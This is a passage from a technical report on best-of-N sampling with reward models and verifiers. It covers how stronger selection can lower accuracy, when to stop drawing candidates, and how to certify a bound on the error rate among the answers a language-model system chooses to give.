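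Training the reward model on more data can slightly delay the point where stronger selection stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes the limit set by log M, stronger selection brings no further gain. In tests with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

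#### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The bell-curve formula for the overestimate cannot explain a fall in quality, because it assumes that the reward model's errors are equally large for good and bad answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) drop this assumption in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* and look separately at the scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem.

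Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many candidates, only the highest scores matter, so the group with more extreme high scores usually supplies the winner. This gives four patterns as N grows:

| | Correct answers dominate the highest scores | Incorrect answers dominate the highest scores |
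|---|---|---|
| A correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| An incorrect answer usually outscores a correct one | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the rise and fall occurs when correct answers have the higher average but incorrect answers have the wider spread. The turning point is roughly

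N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the turning point is about 7 candidates. If it is 1.25, the turning point is about 3,000. A small mistake in estimating the spread can therefore make the formula useless for choosing N, a problem that the next section takes up.

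Yano and colleagues also used six reward models to score real answers to mathematics and programming problems. Their data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. When both are true, accuracy rises and then falls as N grows.

This pattern also undermines the threshold. In the example with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the average scores are 1 and 0, and there are equal numbers of each. An answer that scores 1.8 has a 69% chance of being correct, but the chance falls to 60% at a score of 3 and 37% at 4. Raising τ above 1.8 would therefore make the released answers less reliable. Logistic calibration would not reveal this, because it assumes that a higher score always means a higher probability of being correct.

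### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* averages the scores of several reward models so that their individual errors partly cancel. If k models have errors of the same size σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error to 45% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces it only to 82%, and adding more can't bring it below 77%. Arbuzov also says that averaging a panel of human or AI judges removes their individual errors but not their shared ones. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. *Helping or Herding?*, discussed earlier, reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

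A second scorer may help more if the system uses it only to check the winner, as in the earlier example of ranking before filtering. If the two models' errors are independent, the risk of passing a bad answer does not grow with N. Hu and Tang found a similar benefit when they tested the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used in selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about six percentage points.

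### Pessimistic selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how much quality best-of-N can lose compared with an ideal way of choosing answers. One part of the limit shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part grows as √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the language model's ordinary answers. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss grows as √N.

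Their alternative, called *inference-time pessimism*, avoids always choosing the highest score. It gives each candidate y a weight of

max(0, (r(x, y) − h) / β),

and chooses the cutoff h so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and shows the first one it accepts. Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.37, and the system would choose the top candidate about 67% of the time, the next about 29% and the third about 4%. A larger β spreads the choice more evenly. Once N is large enough, the guarantee for a given β no longer gets worse as N grows.

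Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with pessimistic selection at N = 8,192, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini, three benchmarks and four reward models. The clearest difference came on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer and pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. Pessimistic selection did better in eight of the twelve combinations, but many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favored pessimistic selection, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but not the best N for best-of-N.

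Pessimism limits gains when the reward model is good. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that Huang and colleagues' method stopped improving early, even where more candidates could still have helped. Hsu and colleagues' method adjusts its caution for each prompt, choosing more cautiously when many candidates score close to the maximum and more like best-of-N when high scores are rare. In tests with up to 1,024 candidates, it was more accurate than the pessimistic method and avoided best-of-N's later decline. But its estimate of how the top scores are distributed can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 candidates.

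Neither method replaces the threshold, because both still return an answer when every candidate is wrong.

### Scoring the candidates together

The scorers described so far score each candidate separately, so their scores don't reflect whether 60 of 64 candidates agree or all 64 differ. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a verifier that scores all the candidates together. It estimates the probability that each final answer is correct, using the language model's internal representations of the answers and information about which ones are equivalent.

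Most tests of the verifier used mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model writing the answers. On problems from the AMC12 competition, the verifier's best-of-64 accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that judged each answer separately. On the harder AIME competition, the verifier's Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) was roughly half that of a small network that judged each answer separately.

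The winners' scores were also better calibrated, which matters more for abstention. But Kim and colleagues did not measure coverage or selective error at a fixed threshold, and better average calibration does not guarantee a particular error rate among the released answers.

A verifier can use agreement between candidates without simply trusting the majority. In one example, only one of 16 candidates was correct. A verifier that judged them separately gave that candidate the highest score, but adding up the scores of matching answers made a wrong answer win. The joint verifier instead learns from labelled examples how much weight to give agreement. Replacing the check for equivalent answers with a coin flip during both training and testing lowered its best-of-64 accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

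The joint verifier needs access to the language model's internal states, which many commercial services do not provide. Its advantage became clear only with about 16 or more candidates. All the tests used mathematics, where a program can usually check whether two answers match.

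## How many candidates to draw, and when to stop

Best-of-N draws all N candidates even if the first is good enough. A variant that uses less compute draws candidates one at a time and shows the first that scores at least τ. If none of the N candidates reaches τ, it returns "I don't know".

Given the same candidates and τ, this *draw-until-pass* rule abstains on the same questions as best-of-N. The two rules differ in how much compute they use and which passing answer the user sees.

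### Why more draws don't improve accuracy on one question

For one question, let p be the chance that a draw is correct, T the chance that a correct answer passes, and F the chance that a wrong answer passes. A draw produces a correct answer that passes with probability pT and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)F. Otherwise the system rejects it and draws again with the same chances as before. An answer shown after one draw is therefore exactly as reliable as one shown after twenty:

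accuracy when answering = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

This formula does not depend on N, which affects only the chance of abstaining. That chance is (1 − q)^N, where q = pT + (1 − p)F is the chance that a single draw passes.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses an example with p = 0.4, T = 0.9 and F = 0.47, which gives an accuracy of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.282), or 56%.

| Most draws allowed, N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
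|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 36% | 13% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Correct answer shown | 36% | 49% | 54% | 56% |
| Wrong answer shown | 28% | 38% | 42% | 44% |
| Accuracy when answering | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Drawing more candidates increases coverage without changing the ratio of right to wrong answers. With early stopping, the system draws only 1.5 candidates on average when N = 5.

Improving accuracy requires a better language model or a better check. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) rewrites the formula in terms of odds, so that a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F. In the example, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.28. A second check with the same T and F, and with errors independent of the first, would raise them to 2.4, or 71% accuracy. A check with T = F doesn't change the odds, however many candidates it is used on.

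Extra draws can still help indirectly, by making a stricter threshold practical. Suppose a higher τ lowers T to 0.6 and F to 0.1. Accuracy rises to 80%, but a single draw now ends in "I don't know" 70% of the time. Five draws reduce that to 17%, and sixteen to 0.3%. Iyengar found a similar pattern on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and there was no other attempt. The best plan used a lenient threshold with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more.

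With at least two attempts, submitting the highest-scoring one solved more of the same issues than any threshold tested. That comparison counted abstentions as failures, which favors the method that always answers. The result doesn't contradict the formula, which covers only rules that treat all passing candidates alike. When the system picks the highest-scoring candidate, accuracy can change with N, as described in the previous section.

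If F is zero, every answer shown is correct, and the only reason to limit N is the compute it takes. Formal proof checkers come close to this. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference a good check makes. On software issues with automatic tests, going from one sample to 250 raised the share solved from 15.9% to 56%. On 128 mathematics problems without such tests, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share with at least one correct answer in the pool from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a majority vote or reward model chose the answer, the share answered correctly rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

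### Why the extra answers come from harder questions

The formula holds for a single question, but p varies between questions. On those mathematics problems, a single draw from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten draws would find a correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates that the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

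Easy questions usually get an answer on the first draw, so later draws mostly add answers to hard ones, as in the previous section's example. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe this with two kinds of programming task. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. Every correct program passes the tests, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results:

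| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, as a share of all tasks | 67% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Wrong among the new answers | 16% | 42% | 58% | 62% | 62% |
| Selective error so far | 16% | 21% | 24% | 26% | 27% |

One rejection raises the chance that a task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%.

Another draw is worthwhile only if the answers it adds are correct more often than t = c / (1 + c), the threshold from the penalty rule earlier in this report. When the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one (c = 1), t is 0.5 and the system should stop after two draws. At c = 4, t is 0.8 and it should stop after one. Above about c = 5, it should not attempt these tasks at all. These limits apply even if computing is free.

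#### The 2024 experiment

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, using language models from 2024 and earlier. They used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and a much larger set, HumanEval+, to determine whether a program was really correct. For example, one task asked for only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, which would turn 2.5 into 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

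The researchers took 200 programs per task from each model and simulated drawing them in 1,000 random orders. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared.

The best number depends on the model and the cost. With more draws, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. The best limit for those models was much higher, especially at low costs, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also excluded tasks whose tests rejected any correct program. A verifier that often rejects correct answers would give more reason to draw again.

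The experiment also showed that extra draws cannot always make up for a weak model. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing attempts, the weak model cannot match its accuracy under this rule, however many draws it gets.

#### What newer work adds

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about sampling mathematics solutions for training data. Drawing many samples adds solutions to very hard problems that fewer samples would have left unanswered, and those solutions are the least reliable.

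Iyengar reports that, across 17 models on HumanEval, stronger models' wrong programs passed the tests more often, with 31% of GPT-4o's passing compared with 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's. This is compatible with the result about weak models from Stroebl and colleagues, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass (F), while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, every correct program passes, and wrong programs pass at the rates above. About 3% of the strong model's passing programs would then be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

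A developer who upgrades the language model should recheck the threshold τ. With 16 of 19 reward models, a fixed τ let through more wrong mathematics answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. The effect disappeared when Iyengar reset τ for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

Iyengar proposes choosing N by running a small labelled pilot, for example with 32 candidates per question, to measure how p, T and F vary. The method then predicts the results of different plans and picks the best. On new questions, its plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The method has to allow for questions that are hard for every model and mistakes that every judge misses. Treating errors as independent roughly tripled its loss on one mathematics test, from 0.54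 to 1.69 points.

These plans maximize the number of correct answers and score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so more draws can never lower the expected score. Iyengar's results therefore do not conflict with a best limit of five draws when the penalty for a wrong answer is 4. A developer who wants to penalize wrong answers could use the same pilot but would have to subtract the penalty, c, for each one.

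### When repeated checking backfires

Another way to use compute is to check the same candidate several times. A majority vote over many checks would remove most of a judge's mistakes if they were random, but a judge that accepts a persuasive wrong answer once is likely to accept it again.

In Iyengar's example, F is 0.47 because wrong answers come in two kinds. Sixty percent of them pass 75% of checks, and the other 40% pass only 5%. A majority vote over many checks accepts all of the first kind and none of the second, so F rises to 0.60. The vote doesn't accept more correct answers, because 90% of them pass every check and the other 10% pass none. Accuracy when answering therefore falls from 56% to 50%, and even a vote over three checks lowers it to 54%.

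Voting lowers accuracy exactly when it raises the ratio of F to T, so it can increase F without hurting accuracy. For example, if every correct answer instead passed 60% of individual checks, a large majority vote would accept all of them, and accuracy would rise from 46% to 53%.

Requiring every check to pass works differently from a majority vote. In the first example, requiring two checks to pass raises accuracy from 56% to 64%, less than the 71% that independent checks would give, and rejects more candidates.

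Iyengar tested majority votes on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, picking one of eight language-model judges at random for each check. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Nine checks instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% more | 25% fewer |
| Correct answers accepted | 3% more | 7% more |
| Average limit on accuracy | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |
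| Change in share solved, N = 64 or fewer | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so adding votes mostly repeated the same mistake. The judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, but always using nine checks still did worse overall than adjusting the number, because each check took as much compute as generating another candidate.

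*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, finer scoring scales and separate criteria all improved a verifier, and that the better verifier improved best-of-N on long tasks involving software, robots or medical decisions. Developers need to measure whether repetition helps for each verifier and type of question. They can do this by having the verifier check a few hundred labelled answers several times each and comparing the changes in T and F.

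### Paying per draw: Pandora's box

The draw-until-pass rule stops at the first answer that is good enough. If better answers are worth more, it may be worthwhile to keep drawing. Economists study this choice as the *Pandora's box problem*, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Each closed box contains an unknown reward, and the player pays a fee to open it. The player can open boxes one by one, stop at any time, and keep the best reward found.

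For a language model, opening a box means drawing and scoring another candidate. Let g be the price of a draw, in the same units as the reward. If the best reward so far is m, another draw with reward R improves it by max(R − m, 0). The *reservation value* z is the level at which the average improvement just covers the price:

average of max(R − z, 0) = g.

When all the boxes are alike and their reward distribution is known, the best policy is to draw until a reward reaches z, because another draw is worthwhile only while the best reward so far is below z.

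If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one more draw improves on a current best of m by (1 − m)² / 2 on average. Setting this equal to g, the smallest average improvement that justifies another draw, gives a stopping threshold of z = 1 − √(2g). With g = 0.005, z is 0.9. Each draw has a 10% chance of reaching that threshold, so the system needs ten draws on average and ends with an average reward of 0.95. Best-of-N has an average reward of N / (N + 1), so it would need 19 draws to reach the same average. The threshold rule uses fewer draws because it stops as soon as a good enough candidate appears, and the reduction approaches one half for large N.

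#### Putting rewards on one scale

In practice, the system doesn't know the reward distribution for a new prompt, and rewards are not on the same scale from one prompt to the next. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, measure each reward r against κ, an estimate of the reward that only the top 1% of answers to the same prompt would reach. They convert r to an "acceptance rate",

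min(2e^r / (e^r + e^κ), 1).

An answer at or above κ gets 1, and an answer one point below it gets 0.54. After a few draws, the method fits a curve to the higher rewards and uses it to estimate both κ and the reservation value. It sets the reservation value on the high side at first so that a bad estimate does not make it stop too early.

In tests on 200 prompts with four small language models and two reward models, the method reached the same average acceptance rate as best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer draws, and the savings grew as the target rose. *BEACON* (2025) also stops when the expected improvement is too small to justify another draw. It starts with a rough prior for the mean and spread of a prompt's rewards, updates it after every draw, and sets a maximum number of draws.

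Drawing one candidate at a time is slow, however, because a server can often generate many at once. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* therefore uses at most two batches. It replaces each reward with its *win rate*, the chance that a new answer to the same prompt would score lower. Win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so if the best answer so far has a win rate of u, a second batch of n candidates improves it on average by

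n / (n + 1) − u + uⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1).

With n = 10, the expected improvement is 0.038 at u = 0.9 but only 0.002 at u = 0.98. The system draws the second batch if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty that includes waiting time. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, so it is less likely to continue when the server is busy.

Ignoring waiting time, the method matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer candidates. It would have saved 25.0% if it had known the true reward distributions, and drawing one candidate at a time with that knowledge would have saved 48.75%. Estimation errors and the limit of two batches thus remove much of the possible saving. When waiting time was counted, the combined saving in candidates and waiting time was close to zero if larger batches took no longer to generate, and up to 28.2% if generation time grew in proportion to batch size. The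 waiting times were simulated, so results on a real server could differ.

More flexible batching is hard in general. In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) study boxes opened in batches with a setup cost. They rule out most simple strategies and prove that even approximating the best strategy is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. The problem is easier for a single language model with a known reward distribution. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* notes that the best policy is then to draw batches of a fixed size until a reward clears a fixed level.

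All these savings are measured at equal *reward*. If the reward model overrates some answers, a stopping rule can select them just as best-of-N can.

### When to stop drawing and when to answer

The system can use a reservation value to decide when another draw is no longer worth the compute, but not to decide whether the best answer so far is good enough to show. Kalayci and colleagues' method always returns the best answer it has found.

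The difference matters especially when rewards are rescaled for each prompt. In the church tower example, where every answer was wrong, suppose "112 steps" outscores 95% of the model's other guesses. Its win rate is then 0.95, above the reservation value of 0.9 calculated earlier, so the system would stop and show it. Every question reaches a win rate of 0.9 after ten draws on average, whether its answers are excellent or all invented. Rescaling removes the information about whether a question has any good answers, as subtracting the pool's average did earlier in the report.

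A system that may abstain therefore needs two tests. One uses the rescaled reward to decide whether to draw more candidates, and the other compares the original score, or a calibrated probability, with a threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain.

| | Best answer clears the threshold | Best answer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Another draw is worth its price | Draw again for a better answer | Draw again |
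| Another draw is not worth its price | Show the answer | "I don't know" |

With a calibrated verifier, both decisions can use the same scale. Under the cost rule, an answer with probability p of being correct is worth (1 + c)p − c, and "I don't know" is worth 0, like a box that is already open. If the system knew exactly how likely each draw was to succeed, its reservation value would never change, so it would either abstain before the first draw or continue until an answer was good enough. Without a fixed limit on draws, giving up partway makes sense only if the failures so far provide information about the question. They do in Stroebl and colleagues' model, where a task is almost certainly a hard one after two rejections.

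## Guarantees on the error rate among answered questions

The thresholds discussed so far rest on estimates from a calibration set, which is only a sample. If 10% of the answers a threshold lets through are wrong on that set, 15% may be wrong on later questions. A developer who wants to promise users an error rate needs a *certified threshold*, which has a statistical bound on its selective error for future questions of the same kind.

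A certificate depends on the target α (alpha), which is the highest selective error the developer will accept, and on δ (delta), which is the accepted risk of certifying a threshold that misses the target. With both at 10%, the certificate guarantees with 90% confidence that at most 10% of the answers are wrong. The confidence level describes the procedure, not the individual threshold. If a thousand developers each drew their own calibration set and ran the procedure, on average at most a hundred would get a threshold whose true selective error is above 10%.

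### Certifying one threshold

Suppose the developer fixes τ in advance, runs the system on new questions and labels the answers it shows. Of m answers, e are wrong. If the true selective error is b and the questions are independent, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The upper bound on the selective error is the value of b at which e or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

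Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. Any larger b would make so few errors even less likely, so the developer rules it out. Statisticians call this the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, after a paper of 1934. The threshold passes if the bound is no higher than α.

When there are no errors, the left side is just (1 − b)^m. A system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 10.9% chance of giving 21 right answers in a row and a 9.8% chance of giving 22. Certifying 10% selective error with 90% confidence therefore takes at least 22 answered questions. Each error raises the number:

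| Errors among the answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed, one threshold | 22 | 38 | 52 | 65 |
| Answers needed, twenty thresholds | 51 | 72 | 90 | 106 |

An observed error rate equal to the target is never enough to guarantee the target. On Natural Questions, GopherCite gave roughly 8 bad answers out of 80, an observed error rate of 10%. For a threshold fixed in advance, those counts would give an upper bound of about 16% on the true error rate.

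These numbers include only questions the system answers. At 50% coverage, getting 22 answers takes about 44 questions, but the developer has to label only the 22 answers.

### Searching for a threshold

Developers usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one that lets the system answer the most questions. But each extra threshold is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The simplest protection is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. If each of twenty bounds has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 10%. This stricter requirement takes more data. As the bottom row of the table shows, a threshold then needs at least 51 answers to pass, even if all of them are correct.

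Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of attempts with a binary search:

1. Sort the calibration questions by score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle score and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound for the answers at or above it.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold, halfway through the lower scores that remain. Otherwise, try a stricter one, halfway through the higher scores.
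4. Repeat until the range cannot be halved further, and return the last threshold with its bound.

With 5,000 calibration questions, the search tries 13 thresholds, so each bound uses δ/13 instead of δ/5,000.

They tested this on image classifiers with δ = 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, the classifier got about 6.5% wrong when it labelled every image. With a target error rate of 1%, it labelled 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, where a prediction counted as right if the correct label was among five guesses, a classifier with a target of 2% labelled 59% of the images and got 1.9% of those wrong. The calibration sets had about 5,000 and 25,000 images, far more than the number of written answers most developers can label.

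The search assumes that a stricter threshold is always safer, which was not true in the ten-question example at the start of the report. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) points out that the search may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the target. A developer can at least notice this failure, because the algorithm returns the bound along with the threshold.

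### A bound on all questions is weaker than a bound on answers

Some guarantees that appear to limit selective error actually limit the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly, which is coverage × selective error. A system meets a 5% limit on this share if it answers 5% of questions and gets them all wrong, or if it never answers.

This share is attractive to researchers because it can only fall as the threshold rises, which allows a much simpler rule. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use *conformal risk control*, which picks the lowest threshold at which

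(wrong answers in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n counts all the calibration questions, including those the system declines. With 200 questions and α = 10%, the rule tolerates 19 wrong answers. With no wrong answers, nine questions are enough.

The rule relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent questions from one source are exchangeable, and so are questions drawn at random from a fixed list. Suppose that at some threshold the system would wrongly answer 20 of 201 questions. If each of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one, the chance of a wrong answer to the new question is 20/201, just under 10%. The developer doesn't know the outcome for the new question, so the rule adds 1 to the error count, as if the answer were wrong. The guarantee is an average over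 calibration sets, so any particular set may produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit.

In one test, Google's Gemini Pro answered reasoning questions about people's schedules. The system was calibrated on 3,200 questions, with a limit of 10% of all questions answered wrongly. When it scored each answer by how many of ten extra samples agreed with it, it abstained on 12% of questions and answered 8.2% wrongly. When it scored each answer by its likelihood, it abstained on 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. Both results meet the limit, but dividing by the fraction of questions answered gives a selective error of about 9.3% for the agreement score and 10.8% for likelihood.

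The difference grows as coverage falls. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of limit to a vote among 16 solutions, weighted by reward score. The system answers if the winning answer's share of the vote is high enough. With Qwen3-8B, 200 calibration problems and a 10% limit, the system answered 55% of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark and got about 17% of those wrong. The limit had to be lowered to 5% to bring selective error down to about 10%, and the system then answered 45% of the problems.

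A developer can convert a bound on the share of all questions answered wrongly into a bound on selective error by dividing it by coverage. If the system answers half of all questions and wrongly answers at most 5% of all questions, its selective error is at most 10%.

### Guarantees for batches and for sets of answers

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, consider a system that receives many questions at once and releases some of the answers. They limit the average share of bad answers in the released batch, which statisticians call the *false discovery rate*. For m new questions and n calibration questions, the method estimates this share at a given threshold as

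(m / (n + 1)) × (1 + bad calibration answers that pass) / (new answers that pass),

and uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is no higher than α. For example, with 499 calibration questions, 500 new ones, 9 bad calibration answers that pass and 200 new answers that pass, the estimate is 10/200, or 5%.

This is closer to selective error, but a batch from which the system releases nothing counts as having no errors. For a batch of one question, the estimate becomes the conformal risk control rule above, and the method limits only the chance that the system gives a wrong answer. The method therefore suits an office processing radiology reports in bulk better than it suits a chatbot.

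On TriviaQA, Gui and colleagues limited the error rate among released answers to 5%. They could then release about half of the correct answers written by LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none of those written by the weaker OPT-13B. They needed only a few hundred labelled questions. When they instead treated the models' own confidence as a probability, without calibration, they exceeded the limit and released fewer correct answers.

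*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) returns a set of answers instead of one. The system draws answers one at a time, discards those that are low-quality or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when its confidence that the set contains an acceptable answer is high enough. Calibration sets the cutoffs for quality, similarity and confidence. The guarantee limits how often the final set contains no acceptable answer. It therefore covers the failure in which the pool has no good candidate, but not the one in which a reward model picks a bad candidate over a good one. The user still has to find the good answer in the set.

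| Method | What it limits | How the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Wrong answers among those shown | For at least 1 − δ of calibration sets |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, Gu and colleagues | Wrong answers among all questions | On average over calibration sets |
| Gui and colleagues | Bad answers among those released from a batch | On average, with empty batches counted as zero |
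| Quach and colleagues | Sets with no acceptable answer | For at least 1 − δ of calibration sets |

Only the first row matches the promise that a user who receives an answer would probably expect.

### How often a small calibration set yields a certificate

A procedure that cannot certify any threshold has to abstain on every question. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, measured how often this happens when labels are scarce. The study tested seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. It used the Clopper–Pearson bound, up to twenty thresholds and δ = 10%.

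The main comparison used three scores for each model, giving 21 combinations of model and score. One score came from the probabilities of the tokens in the solution, another from words decoded from the model's internal states, and the third from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on those states. For each combination, Balaji redrew the calibration and test problems 1,000 times and counted how often the procedure issued a certificate. Balaji set the targets relative to each model's base error, since certifying the base error shows little when a system could meet that target by answering everything.

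| Target | Certificate issued | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the base error | 33% of draws | 21% |
| Three quarters of the base error | 10% | 5% |
| Half the base error | 1% | 0.4% |

Draws without a certificate count as zero in the coverage figures. At three quarters of the base error, 15 of the 21 combinations produced a certificate in at most 10% of draws.

Qwen3-8B got only about 9% of the problems wrong, and its calibration set had 74 problems, including about seven errors. Certifying even this base error rate required at least 58 solutions to score above the threshold, with no errors among them. With one error, the required number would have exceeded the size of the calibration set. Certificates were therefore usually all or nothing, and when the procedure issued one at the base-error target, the system answered between 32% and 86% of the test problems.

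A better score helped more than a better model. At the base-error target, the probe gave two to three times the coverage of the other scores. In a simulation with 16% base error and a 12% target, Balaji varied how often a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. When this rate was 76%, most calibration sets of about 200 or more problems produced a certificate, and with about 500 or more the system could answer half the questions. When it was 66%, even 3,000 problems were not enough to reach half.

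Balaji also tried a batch method that limits the false discovery rate, and on average it released nothing in 74% of draws. It compares each new answer only with the wrong calibration answers, so an accurate model leaves few answers for comparison. With 25 wrong calibration answers and a 10% limit, it must release either at least 38.5% of a batch or nothing. Gui and colleagues' version divides by the size of the whole calibration set. If that set had 100 answers, the minimum would be about 10%, so their method should release answers more often than Balaji's result suggests.

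### Why a valid procedure can issue mostly wrong certificates

A 90% guarantee covers all calibration sets, including those for which the procedure issues no certificate. Those sets count as successes because a system that never answers makes no errors. But a developer acts only on issued certificates, and the guarantee is much weaker for those.

Real test sets are too small to show whether a certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated scores with a known error rate and drew 20,000 calibration sets for each setting:

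| Base error | Problems | Correct outscores wrong | Target | Certificate issued | Wrong, of all draws | Wrong, of issued certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 154 | 82% | 12% | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 154 | 71% | 12% | 11% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 154 | 71% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 78 | 76% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |

In every row, wrong certificates occur in far fewer than the permitted 10% of draws. In the last row, though, more than two thirds of the certificates issued are wrong. The score is too weak for the target, so in nearly all the calibration sets that pass, the errors happened to get low scores.

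In general, if the procedure issues a certificate in a share P of draws, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P. With δ = 10%, a procedure that issues certificates in 10% of draws or fewer could be valid even if every certificate it issued were wrong. In the simulation, the true error behind the wrong certificates was only slightly above the target. In the third row, where the target was 8%, the typical wrong certificate had a true selective error of about 9%.

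Balaji's remedy is to test each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing it. The developer lists the thresholds in advance, using separate training problems, then tests them from strict to loose, stopping at the first failure and returning the last threshold that passed. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The first threshold must also be loose enough to produce a sufficient number of answers. With 22 expected answers, the test would allow no errors, while with 66 it allows three. Balaji picks the starting point by simulation before anyone labels the calibration set.

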